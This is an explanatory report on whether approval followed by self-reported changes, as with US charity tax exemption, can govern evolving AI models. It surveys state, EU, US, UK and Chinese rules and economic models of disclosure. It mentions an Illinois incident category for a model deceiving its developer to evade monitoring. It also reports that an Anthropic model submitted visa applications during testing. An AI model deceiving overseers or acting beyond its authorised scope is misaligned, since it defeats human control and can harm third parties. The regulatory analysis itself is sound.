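# Can one-time approval plus self-reported changes govern evolving AI systems?

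## How approval followed by self-reporting works, and where AI rules use it

Many regulators examine an applicant once, grant it a status, and then learn about later changes mainly from the holder's own reports. US tax officials supervise charities this way. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants use versions of the same design, usually with more inspection. Developers keep altering AI models after release. Whether this design could govern those models depends on how well each part works and how many of the parts AI rules contain.

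A US organisation that wants tax exemption as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code applies once to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The full application, Form 1023, requires the founding documents, a description of past and planned activities, the pay of officers and directors, and several years of actual or projected finances. Small organisations can use a shorter form. An IRS specialist reads the file and sometimes writes back with questions. If the IRS approves the application, it sends a determination letter, which has no expiry date. The organisation then owes no federal income tax on most of its income, and its donors can deduct their gifts.

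From then on, most charities write and file their own annual return. Those with gross receipts of at least $200,000 or assets of at least $500,000 fill in the full Form 990, which covers income, spending, executive pay, governance and the year's programmes. An officer signs it under penalty of perjury. The charity must show it to anyone who asks, so journalists, donors and researchers, as well as the IRS, read these returns.

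In three questions on Form 990, a charity must state whether it began a significant new programme, dropped or significantly altered an existing one, or made significant changes to its governing documents. If it answers yes to any of them, it describes the change in its own words on a supplementary page. The IRS does not issue a new letter in response, and the charity keeps its status if the agency does nothing. Under Treasury regulations, however, a charity can rely on its letter only while its character, purposes and methods of operation stay substantially the same.

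The smallest charities, with receipts normally of $50,000 or less, file only an electronic postcard, Form 990-N. On it they give their name, address, tax number, principal officer and a few similar items. The form has no question about what the charity does, so a charity could replace its entire programme and still complete the form accurately.

### The four working parts

The charity system has an initial approval, a rule for which changes must be reported, a self-report and a follow-up. A hypothetical case shows the assumptions behind each part. A charity gains charitable status by promising free tutoring for poor pupils. Three years later, it lets a test-preparation company sell courses to the same families and takes a share of the revenue.

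The first approval relies on the assumptions that the examination covered what matters and that what operates later will still resemble what was examined. For a new charity, the IRS mostly reviews a plan. Its specialist approved free tutoring and had no reason to ask about a commercial partner that did not yet exist.

A reportable change is one large enough that the rule in force requires the holder to disclose it or seek a new review. The rule depends on somebody being able to describe such changes in advance, and on the holder interpreting that description as the regulator would. In this case, the charity's board has to decide whether the sales arrangement is a "significant" change to the tutoring programme, and the form gives no percentage or dollar threshold. If the board decides the change is minor, the IRS never learns that the question came up.

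Self-reporting depends on the charity knowing what happened, filing the form, and filling it in truthfully. The follow-up is whatever the regulator does next, which can include reading and checking the return, inspecting the charity, penalising it, or revoking its approval. Follow-up works only if someone reads the return and can compare it with something the charity did not write.

Each part depends on the one before it, so a weakness early in the chain is hard to repair later. An IRS reviewer with unlimited time could study every line of the tutoring charity's return and find nothing, because the board had filtered out the relevant fact before anyone wrote the return. The fact would come to light only through a separate source, such as a parent's complaint, an employee who talks, or an audit of the accounts.

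### Why regulators accept this design

The most obvious reason to use self-reporting is the labor it saves the regulator. Suppose a million charities each made one notable change a year and a specialist needed ten hours to examine each change. Examining them all would take ten million hours a year, or roughly 5,000 people working full time. Self-reporting moves most of this work to the charities and lets the regulator spend its time on the few returns that look wrong.

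Self-reporting also avoids delays. A charity that had to wait for permission before opening a second food bank would open it months late, and most such changes are harmless. The same reasoning appears throughout US AI policy. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, begins with a commitment not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

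Another reason for self-reporting is that the holder learns of a change first and understands it best, and any regulator would have to ask the holder about it anyway. This supports requiring reports, but not simply trusting them, because a regulator who knows less than the holder will find them hard to check.

The design also saves the most where it is weakest, which is with products that change often. Those products cost the most to re-examine, but their first examination also becomes outdated soonest. A soup kitchen may do the same work for twenty years, while an AI developer may alter a model several times in a year.

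### What AI developers owe before and after a release

Developers of the most capable models already produce documents that resemble parts of the charity scheme. Before release, they test a model's capabilities and safeguards (pre-deployment evaluations), sometimes with a government body or an outside firm, and report the results in a system card published with the model. They also publish a frontier framework, which explains how the company will assess and limit severe risks. Much of the new law makes these practices mandatory. The table shows the position as of December 2026. In it, "operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model, the usual measure of its scale.

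| Rule | Who is covered | Before or at release | After release | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500m annual revenue | Transparency report; large developers also need a published framework | Yearly framework review; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Company website; state Office of Emergency Services | $1m per violation |
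| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | Transparency report, framework and disclosure filing | Incident reports within 72 hours | Company website; new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1m per violation; accounts differ on repeats |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As in California | Disclosure statement on file; transparency report; later a framework | Incident reports within 72 hours; quarterly risk summaries; yearly audit | Company website; state emergency agency; attorney general | $1m, then $3m for repeats |
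| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (duties since August 2025) | Providers on the EU market; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | Notification and technical documentation; under the Code of Practice, a framework and a model report | Serious-incident reports; updated documents | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| US voluntary testing framework (August 2026) | Developers of closed models with advanced capabilities that choose to take part | Government access for up to 30 days | No known duty | Several federal agencies | None |
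| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree to testing | Access to the model | No duty | The institute | None |
| China, security assessment and algorithm filing | Public services able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and official review; algorithm filing within 10 working days of launch | Changes to filed details within 10 working days | Cyberspace Administration of China | 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules; more under other laws |

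An approval requires an examination and the power to refuse, and only China's system has both. The US framework and the UK institute provide an examination, but neither can legally stop a release. California, New York and the EU's rules for general-purpose models require developers to write documents and publish or file them, but no official has to approve the release beforehand.

Illinois is unusual because, from January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the statement as giving business names, office addresses, owners and points of contact. This makes the requirement closer to company registration than to product approval.

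The missing approval also changes what a regulator can do later. The IRS can revoke the tax-exempt status it granted a charity. California grants AI developers no status that it could revoke, so its attorney general must sue for a penalty instead.

### Disclosure laws in three US states

All three state laws apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and impose their heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They mainly address "catastrophic risk", which California and Illinois define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

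In California, every covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the report must give the release date, the kinds of output, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A developer could write it without running a single safety test. The framework matters more, because in it a large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and governs its internal use of its models. If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, although the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define the term.

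Some reports go to the state rather than the public. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up channels to receive reports of critical safety incidents and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but objected in a memorandum that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version that borrows heavily from California's law and ends up with nearly the same rules. Davis Polk, another law firm, summarizes the duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk documents and reporting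 safety incidents.

New York's law differs most from the other two in its regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office inside the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. This may be the most important feature of the three laws, because the office can tighten a vague definition without waiting for the legislature.

Summaries of New York's law disagree, so readers need to know which version each one describes. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, still gives New York a $100 million training-cost threshold and a 100-person threshold for catastrophe. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* treats the cost threshold as part of the original bill and reports that the final text follows California on which models it covers. The penalty is less certain. Morrison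 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, whereas the governor's December 2025 announcement gave $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois uses that two-step scale and adds more reporting requirements. Its transparency report must also list supported languages and restrictions on use, and a published system card can serve as the report if it contains the required items. Large developers must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Every three months, they must send the state emergency agency a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of their own models. Of the three, only Illinois requires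 a yearly independent audit.

What counts as a "critical safety incident" is narrower than the phrase suggests. Illinois lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

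Model misbehavior that hurts no one usually isn't on the list. Even for events that are, the 72-hour period starts only when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred.

### The European Union: heavier duties, still no approval

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, and publish a summary of its training content. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

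The Act doesn't specify how providers must comply, but the Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way. Signing is optional, though a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, signatories send the AI Office an unredacted framework. They also send a model report, normally by the time the model reaches the EU market, that describes the evaluations and explains why the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days.

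This is the fullest self-report that any Western law requires of an AI developer. The AI Office can question the report, order further information, evaluate the model itself and ultimately restrict or recall it. But developers don't need the Office's approval before releasing a model. The EU system therefore has the equivalent of a demanding Form 990, the annual return that US charities file, and strong follow-up, but no equivalent of the determination letter that approves a charity's tax-exempt status.

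The fines also differ greatly in size. For a company with $50 billion in worldwide turnover, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

One requirement in the Act is closer to an approval. AI systems for certain high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, will need a conformity assessment before they go on sale. This requirement does not yet apply, and for most of these uses the provider will carry out the assessment itself.

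### Government testing in the United States and Britain

US federal policy provides for testing AI models but, on paper, does not require developers to pass a test. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The executive order of 2 June told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then offer the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

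Officials finished the resulting framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments that the government invites companies to take. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

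Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about the White House meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports their account that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, restrict employees' access and log who uses it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the ones they would release, which would make the tested model closer to the one released on the first day. Neither the order nor this account mentions any duty to resubmit a model after changing it.

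On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The accord gave no dates for meeting them. In early December, the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026).

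Incident reporting used to be voluntary, but its status is now less clear. On 9 October the White House's AI task force declared that notifying the government of security incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". It demanded immediate disclosure from every AI company but did not say what would happen to a company that did not disclose. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic had told the State Department that, during testing, one of its models had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May. The company had discovered the wider set of incidents only in late September.

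Illinois's definition would probably not have covered this episode, because none of the applications went through and nobody was hurt. If it had, the 72 hours would have started when Anthropic found out, months after the first application.

Approval in the US still appears to be only a proposal. Three bills pending in early December would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies, but apart from emergency orders, most of its measures would wait 18 months. Another is Senator Adam Schiff's licensing bill, the MONITOR Act. Some observers think the US already has an informal approval system, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Schiff's bill would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". The executive order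 contradicts this legally, but a company that depends on federal goodwill might well treat the 30 days as a wait for approval. Because the framework is secret, outsiders have little evidence of what happens in practice.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since it was set up in 2023, but it too relies on developers' consent, which makes its access fragile. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and reversed the request only in October 2026. If a statute required the first examination, a regulator would not lose it because another government objected.

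### China's filing system

China comes closest to the charity model. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, but not to models that companies use only internally. A service needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase that officials read broadly enough to include most public chatbots.

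The two procedures differ considerably. The algorithm filing comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider enters its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report into an online system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The regulator issues a filing number within 30 working days if the materials are complete, so the filing on its own would be disclosure rather than approval.

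The process is an approval because it includes a security assessment. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee tells providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The provider runs these tests itself or hires someone to do it, then applies through the regulator's provincial office. Officials also question the model. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local branches of the regulator were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects.

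Chinese law calls the outcome a filing, not a licence. The difference is mostly formal, since a company that launches a public chatbot without the filing risks an order to suspend the service. By the end of 2024, the regulator had listed 302 generative AI services that had completed the process. The examination covers a lot of political content, so it is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than its strictness suggests. As a regulatory mechanism, it still has all four parts, including a status the state can withdraw.

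Its rule for changes is much lighter than its entry test. When the filed information changes, the provider has ten working days from the change to update the record. This duty covers only what is on the form. If a company retrains its model but keeps the same name, service and type of algorithm, then on a literal reading only its self-assessment report might be out of date. Under the 2022 rules, a provider that fails to update the record gets a warning and an order to correct it. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, it faces a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about $14,000. Penalties under the data and cybersecurity laws can be far larger, but those laws protect data and networks, and an out-of-date filing doesn't necessarily breach them.

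## When it pays a company to report a change

Reporting a change costs a company money. It may have to repeat tests, write up the results and delay a release while somebody reads them. A company that stays silent pays a penalty only if somebody finds out. Economists built a simple model of this choice for environmental and safety rules, and most of it also applies to developers that update AI models.

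### The basic condition

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models a regulator that can examine only some of the people it supervises. Someone who has done something harmful can report it and pay a fixed penalty, r. Someone who stays silent is examined with probability p and pays a larger penalty, s, if the examination exposes the act. A person who cares only about average costs will therefore report if r ≤ ps. With a 10% chance of examination and a $100,000 penalty, silence costs $10,000 on average, so that person should report if the penalty for reporting is $10,000 or less.

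The regulator does best by setting r equal to ps, or slightly below it. Breaking the rule then costs about as much as before, so about as many firms are deterred, but the regulator no longer has to examine those that confess. Suppose 40 of 100 firms have broken a rule and the regulator examines 10% of firms at random, which takes ten examinations. If the 40 confess, the regulator can examine 10% of the other 60, which takes six. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a fixed amount instead of risking a larger fine.

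Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to several acts of different severity and find that the regulator should most often examine the people who report having done nothing. By this logic, a regulator that questions every report it receives but ignores the firms that sent none is focusing on the wrong firms.

For a company that changes a product under a reporting rule, the condition becomes:

R ≤ p(F + L)

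Here R is the cost of reporting, including re-evaluation and delay, p is the chance that somebody discovers a hidden change, F is the fine, and L is everything else the company loses if that happens. The company reports if R is no larger than the right-hand side.

Kaplow and Shavell's model fits AI updates imperfectly. Their r is a penalty, which the regulator can set at any level. R is mostly the real cost of testing and waiting, so the regulator can lower it only by requiring less testing or working faster. Their model also deals with harmful acts, which the regulator wants to deter, whereas most AI updates are harmless or useful. Under strict enforcement, a developer with an R of $5 million would drop any update worth less than $5 million to it, and some of those updates might be safety fixes.

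The regulator may also save less effort. In the simplest version of the model, the regulator has nothing more to do after a confession, but somebody has to read a report about a changed AI system. Kaplow and Shavell allow for handling costs, and their formula implies that when p is 10%, self-reporting saves money only if an examination costs more than nine times as much as processing a report. It isn't obvious that the difference would be that large for a long technical report on an AI system. Still, they note that prompt news of a toxic spill makes it easier to limit the damage, and the same should hold for an AI system that has gained a dangerous ability.

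### What the fines achieve on their own

Suppose reporting a change would cost a developer $5 million in re-evaluation and delay, and being caught hiding it would cost nothing beyond the fine (L = 0). Even if California were certain to discover the change (p = 1), hiding it would cost at most the state's $1 million fine, so better detection alone can't make reporting cheaper than hiding. A court might count several violations in one hidden change, but the expected fine would reach $5 million only with at least five violations at p = 1, or fifty at p = 10%.

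The result is very different under the EU's maximum fine, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in turnover. Dividing $5 million by that fine gives about 0.33%, so reporting pays once the company thinks its chance of getting caught is more than one in 300.

The table gives the lowest p at which reporting pays when R is $5 million. The last column adds an illustrative $50 million of other losses.

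| Fine the company expects | Lowest p if L = 0 | Lowest p if L = $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum) | None | 9.8% |
| $3 million (Illinois, repeat violation) | None | 9.4% |
| $15 million (1% of the EU maximum) | 33% | 7.7% |
| $150 million (10% of the EU maximum) | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| $1.5 billion (EU maximum) | 0.33% | 0.32% |

The statutory figures are all maximum fines, but a company will decide based on the fine it expects. A developer that misjudged whether a change was reportable, and then cooperated, could reasonably hope to pay a small fraction of the maximum. If it expects to pay 1% of the EU maximum, p has to reach a third for reporting to pay. Smaller providers face a lower maximum. Where the Act's €15 million alternative applies, p has to be around 30% even if the provider expects the maximum fine.

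The chance of discovery is also lower than the chance of an examination, because examiners make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell account for this by multiplying p by the chance that an examination recognises the offence. Suppose a regulator examines one update in 50 and notices an undisclosed reportable change in one in ten of the examined updates that contain one. The chance of discovery is then 0.2%. Even at the EU maximum, the expected fine is $3 million, so the company does not report the change.

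The $5 million figure for R may also be unrealistic. A company with $50 billion in turnover takes in about $5.7 million an hour. If delaying an update by a month cost it 1% of that month's revenue, R would rise by about $42 million, and the lowest p at the EU maximum would rise to about 3%. For a minor update that nobody is waiting for, R might be far below $5 million.

### What else a company loses on discovery

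For a developer in California, the decision depends almost entirely on L. Part of L is lost business. A bank that built its fraud checks around one version of a model might cancel its contract if it learned that the developer had quietly replaced that version. L also includes legal liability, since a person suing over an injury would have a stronger case with evidence that the developer hid a change it should have disclosed. Investors might sell their shares, or sue, if the company had assured them that it was following its own safety framework. For a large developer, these losses could easily exceed $50 million, and with losses that large, even California's fine is enough to make reporting pay if p is about 10%.

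However, L includes only the extra loss from hiding the change. Customers who leave because an update made the model worse would also have left after an honest report. L also depends heavily on whether anyone got hurt. If a hidden change harmed nobody, customers have little reason to leave and nobody has grounds to sue. The company has to decide whether to report before it knows how the change will turn out, and it may be too optimistic.

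A report can itself cause losses, because plaintiffs' lawyers can read it as easily as regulators can and may use it to sue the developer. A developer that expects this will add the risk to R.

Discovery may also force the company to do the re-evaluation it skipped. If it does, and L consists only of that $5 million, a $1 million fine makes reporting worthwhile only when p is at least 83%.

Kaplow and Shavell consider why many people stay silent in practice. The penalty reduction for reporting may be too small, and they think it often is. Some people underestimate the penalty or the chance of getting caught. Others don't realise they have anything to report, like a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. An AI developer would be in the same position if an update changed an ability that nobody had retested.

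Finally, some people know that discovery is unlikely in their own case, so a regulator's average detection rate can be misleading. A developer that expected the full $1.5 billion fine if caught would report a change with a 5% chance of discovery but hide one with a 0.1% chance, because the expected fine for hiding it is only $1.5 million.

### Why firms often comply when fines are low

Fines are often low in environmental law too. *Regulatory dealing* examines why firms still comply a significant part of the time in the US, where the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes. A violator it does pursue can expect a penalty that is small compared with the cost of complying.

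In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington proposed a model in which a regulator sorts firms into two groups by their records. The regulator seldom inspects firms in the good group and fines them little. When it catches one breaking the rules, it moves that firm to the bad group, where inspections are frequent and fines are higher. A firm can leave the bad group only after an inspector finds it complying, and even then it has only some probability of being moved. A firm in the bad group therefore has two reasons to comply, to avoid the next fine and to escape the extra scrutiny. Economists call the second incentive "leverage".

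*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the idea with 114 students at Purdue University. Each student chose 61 times between complying and violating, for real money. Students in the good group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the bad group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300.

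In one version, complying cost 200 in either group, but the expected fine in the bad group was only 150. A student who looked only one period ahead would never comply. But each period had a 90% chance of being followed by another, and a student whom an inspector found complying in the bad group had a 90% chance of returning to the good group. A student in the bad group who always violated could expect to lose 1,500 in total, while one who complied in the bad group and violated in the good group could expect to lose about 877.

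The students complied about 63% of the time in the bad group and 11% of the time in the good group. The theory predicts 100% and 0%, so they responded to the incentive less sharply than expected. Cason and Gangadharan explain the difference by assuming that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not always.

The experiment also shows a limitation of Harrington's scheme: firms in the good group cheat. Over many periods, a student following the best strategy would comply only while in the bad group, about 31% of the time. That is still better than the same fines without the two groups, which would produce no compliance.

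Field evidence is consistent with this, though the size of the effect varies. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland's study of American pulp and paper firms, which were inspected more often for one or two quarters after a violation. They also cite Eckert's work on Canadian petroleum storage sites, where inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates a much larger effect for US air pollution rules, under which the worst offenders become "high priority violators". It estimates that without this kind of escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same fines, or fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damage the same. Both figures depend on the accuracy of a fitted model of how plants decide to invest in pollution controls.

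Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, a reply that reuses Harrington's title, points out that Harrington's result relies heavily on all firms being identical and the regulator knowing their compliance costs, and doesn't necessarily hold otherwise. *Regulatory dealing* proposes instead that the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. Firms may also comply out of honesty, to protect their reputation, or to encourage tougher standards that will cost their rivals more.

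Leverage could be strong for AI developers, because they release updates often and would deal with the same regulator each time. Suppose a developer that hid a change had to re-evaluate its next ten updates, including minor ones that it could otherwise release freely. If each re-evaluation cost $5 million, this would add $50 million to L even if no customer left.

The EU's AI Office could use its existing powers to support such a policy, but California has no approved status to downgrade. Raymond's objection also applies, because a regulator usually knows much less than the developer about what a re-evaluation or a delay costs.

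Cason and Gangadharan describe a tax experiment by Alm and colleagues in which people caught cheating were then audited for either earlier or later years. Auditing later years worked less well, because people could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly until the extra scrutiny ended. Pollution regulators usually have to look at later periods, since they can't measure last year's emissions. But if an AI developer keeps every snapshot (fixed version) of a model, an auditor can test the old ones.

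### When silence counts as bad news

A company might report a change without the threat of a fine if silence made it look bad. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, but they know the seller has counted the apples and can't lie about the number. If a box has no label, buyers should assume it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If a seller promises at least six apples, the box must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

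Economists call this process unravelling. A seller with 100 apples in a box labels it to get the best price. A seller with 99 must then do the same, or buyers will assume the box holds fewer, and so on down to the empty box. In Grossman's model, even a monopolist that will never deal with the same customer again discloses what it is selling.

The incentive to report a change depends on claims that outsiders can easily check afterwards. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. An AI developer's score on a public test is like the diamond's weight if the developer names the model snapshot and others can rerun the test on it. A statement that a model has "strong safeguards" is closer to the doctor's boast.

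Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for any interested party that selects evidence for a decision-maker, and gives a regulated firm and its regulator as an example. The party discloses everything if communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect any withholding. The second condition is demanding because the regulator must be able to check even a firm's claim that it has reported everything it knows.

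Milgrom also shows that if a reader has time to absorb only a certain number of facts, the sender will choose the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 200 comparable tests and describes its 20 best results. An alert reader can conclude that the other 180 were no better than the worst of those 20, but can't tell whether they were slightly worse or much worse.

A more basic difficulty with AI updates is that people outside the company often don't know whether a model has changed at all, whereas Grossman's buyers know that there is a box and that the seller has counted the apples. Suppose that in a given month there is an 80% chance of no important change, a 10% chance of an improvement and a 10% chance of a change for the worse. If the company announces only improvements, there has been no important change in eight out of nine silent months. Even a perfectly rational customer would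 become only slightly more suspicious, so the company would lose little by hiding the bad change. Form 990's yes-or-no questions partly avoid this problem, because a charity that conceals a change has to give a false answer.

Cost weakens the argument further. Labelling a box of apples is almost free, but a developer that has to spend $5 million on re-evaluation will do so voluntarily only if doing so brings in at least that much extra from customers.

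*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could reveal or withhold it. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected the other player to react, and on average they were right. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough when they got no information, so the informed players gained by withholding bad news and the unravelling stopped partway.

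A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". The players who lacked suspicion had not received repeated feedback, which matters for AI because its audiences differ in how much feedback they get. A regulator's specialist who reads many reports, and later learns what some of them left out, may become more sceptical, while a chatbot subscriber may never learn that the model changed.

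## What the first approval shows, and how applicants prepare for the test

The assumptions behind a first approval can fail in three ways. The test may be so weak that unqualified applicants pass without deceiving anyone. An applicant may game a reasonable test by preparing for its particular conditions. Or an applicant may pass a sound test and then change.

Reports of changes can help only with the last of these. An applicant that a regulator approved by mistake can keep its status by truthfully reporting "no change" every year.

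### Charities approved on their word

In July 2014 the IRS introduced a three-page application for small charities, Form 1023-EZ. An applicant may use it if it has at most $50,000 in yearly receipts and $250,000 in assets. The applicant ticks boxes to attest, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the legal requirements. It does not send in its founding documents, and until 2018 it did not have to describe its activities. Most applicants soon used the short form, filing 87,954 of them and 73,416 full ones in its first two years, according to IRS figures.

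The law still requires a charity to pass an "organizational test" of its founding documents and an "operational test" of what it does. To pass the first, a corporation must have articles that limit it to charitable or similar purposes. The articles must also dedicate its assets to such purposes if it closes, unless state law does so automatically.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS, checked whether approved charities met the organizational test. It drew a random sample of 420 from about 11,000 corporations in 20 states that posted articles of incorporation online for free, then dropped 12 whose documents it could not find or read. Of the remaining 408, 149 (37%) failed, according to its *2015 Annual Report to Congress* (2015). Seventy had neither an acceptable purpose clause nor an adequate provision for their assets, 54 failed only on the purpose clause,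 and 25 failed only on the asset provision. If the sample is representative, the IRS had wrongly approved about 4,000 charities in those states in nine months.

A reviewer needed 2.7 minutes on average to find and read the articles. At that speed, one person could have checked all 26,064 corporations approved on the short form during that period in about 1,200 hours, well under a working year. Writing to the charities that failed would have taken longer, but the IRS could have made the test much stronger for very little money.

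Later studies in the same 20 states found error rates of 26% in 2016, 42% in 2017 and 46% in 2019, when 159 of 347 organisations failed. By then the IRS had added a box for applicants to describe their mission or main activities in up to 255 characters. In its *Study of the Extent to Which the IRS Continues to Erroneously Approve*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service had expected the box to reduce errors, but the 2019 rate was the highest of the four.

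One reason may be that reviewers paid little attention to the answers. The National Taxpayer Advocate looked through 15,351 approvals from April to June 2018 and found 21 organisations with "LLC" in their names and at least 18 apparent churches. Neither kind may use the short form. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Form 1023-EZ Now Elicits Additional Information* describes this as a quick look, not a representative sample. The 39 errors are a small share of the approvals, but a reviewer could have caught them from the form alone.

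The IRS also pulled a random sample of short-form applications before deciding them and asked for founding documents, finances and a detailed description of activities. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Approves Many Applications for Tax-Exempt Status Almost Automatically* reports that the IRS approved 301 of the first 411 sampled applications, or 73%, compared with 95% of all short-form applications. The approval rate for the sample later settled at 77%. *IRS Inventories FY 2019 EO Accomplishments* reports that an outside consultant found the sampling more than sufficient for statistically valid results.

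Bogus applicants may account for only part of the 22-point gap between 95% and 73%. Of 150 applications that the IRS rejected in this programme, at least 41% came from organisations that were not allowed to use the short form, many of which might have qualified on the full one. Another 41% came from organisations that did not answer the request for information in time. The Taxpayer Advocate Service puts the share of sampled applicants that did not legally qualify at almost 20%. This is about half its own figure of 37%, perhaps because applicants who know that an official will read their articles can fix them first.

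The IRS refused to ask every applicant for founding documents. It said that exemption depends on how an organisation operates, which documents do not show, and that reading them would burden small charities and slow down approvals. The Taxpayer Advocate Service answered that the law requires tests of both the documents and the operations, and that the documents sometimes reveal the operations well enough. One approved organisation's stated purpose was to run a farmers' market, which IRS guidance treats as a private benefit to the sellers. Another applied after its state had dissolved it, according to the Service's *Form 1023-EZ, Adopted to Reduce Form 1023 Processing Times*.

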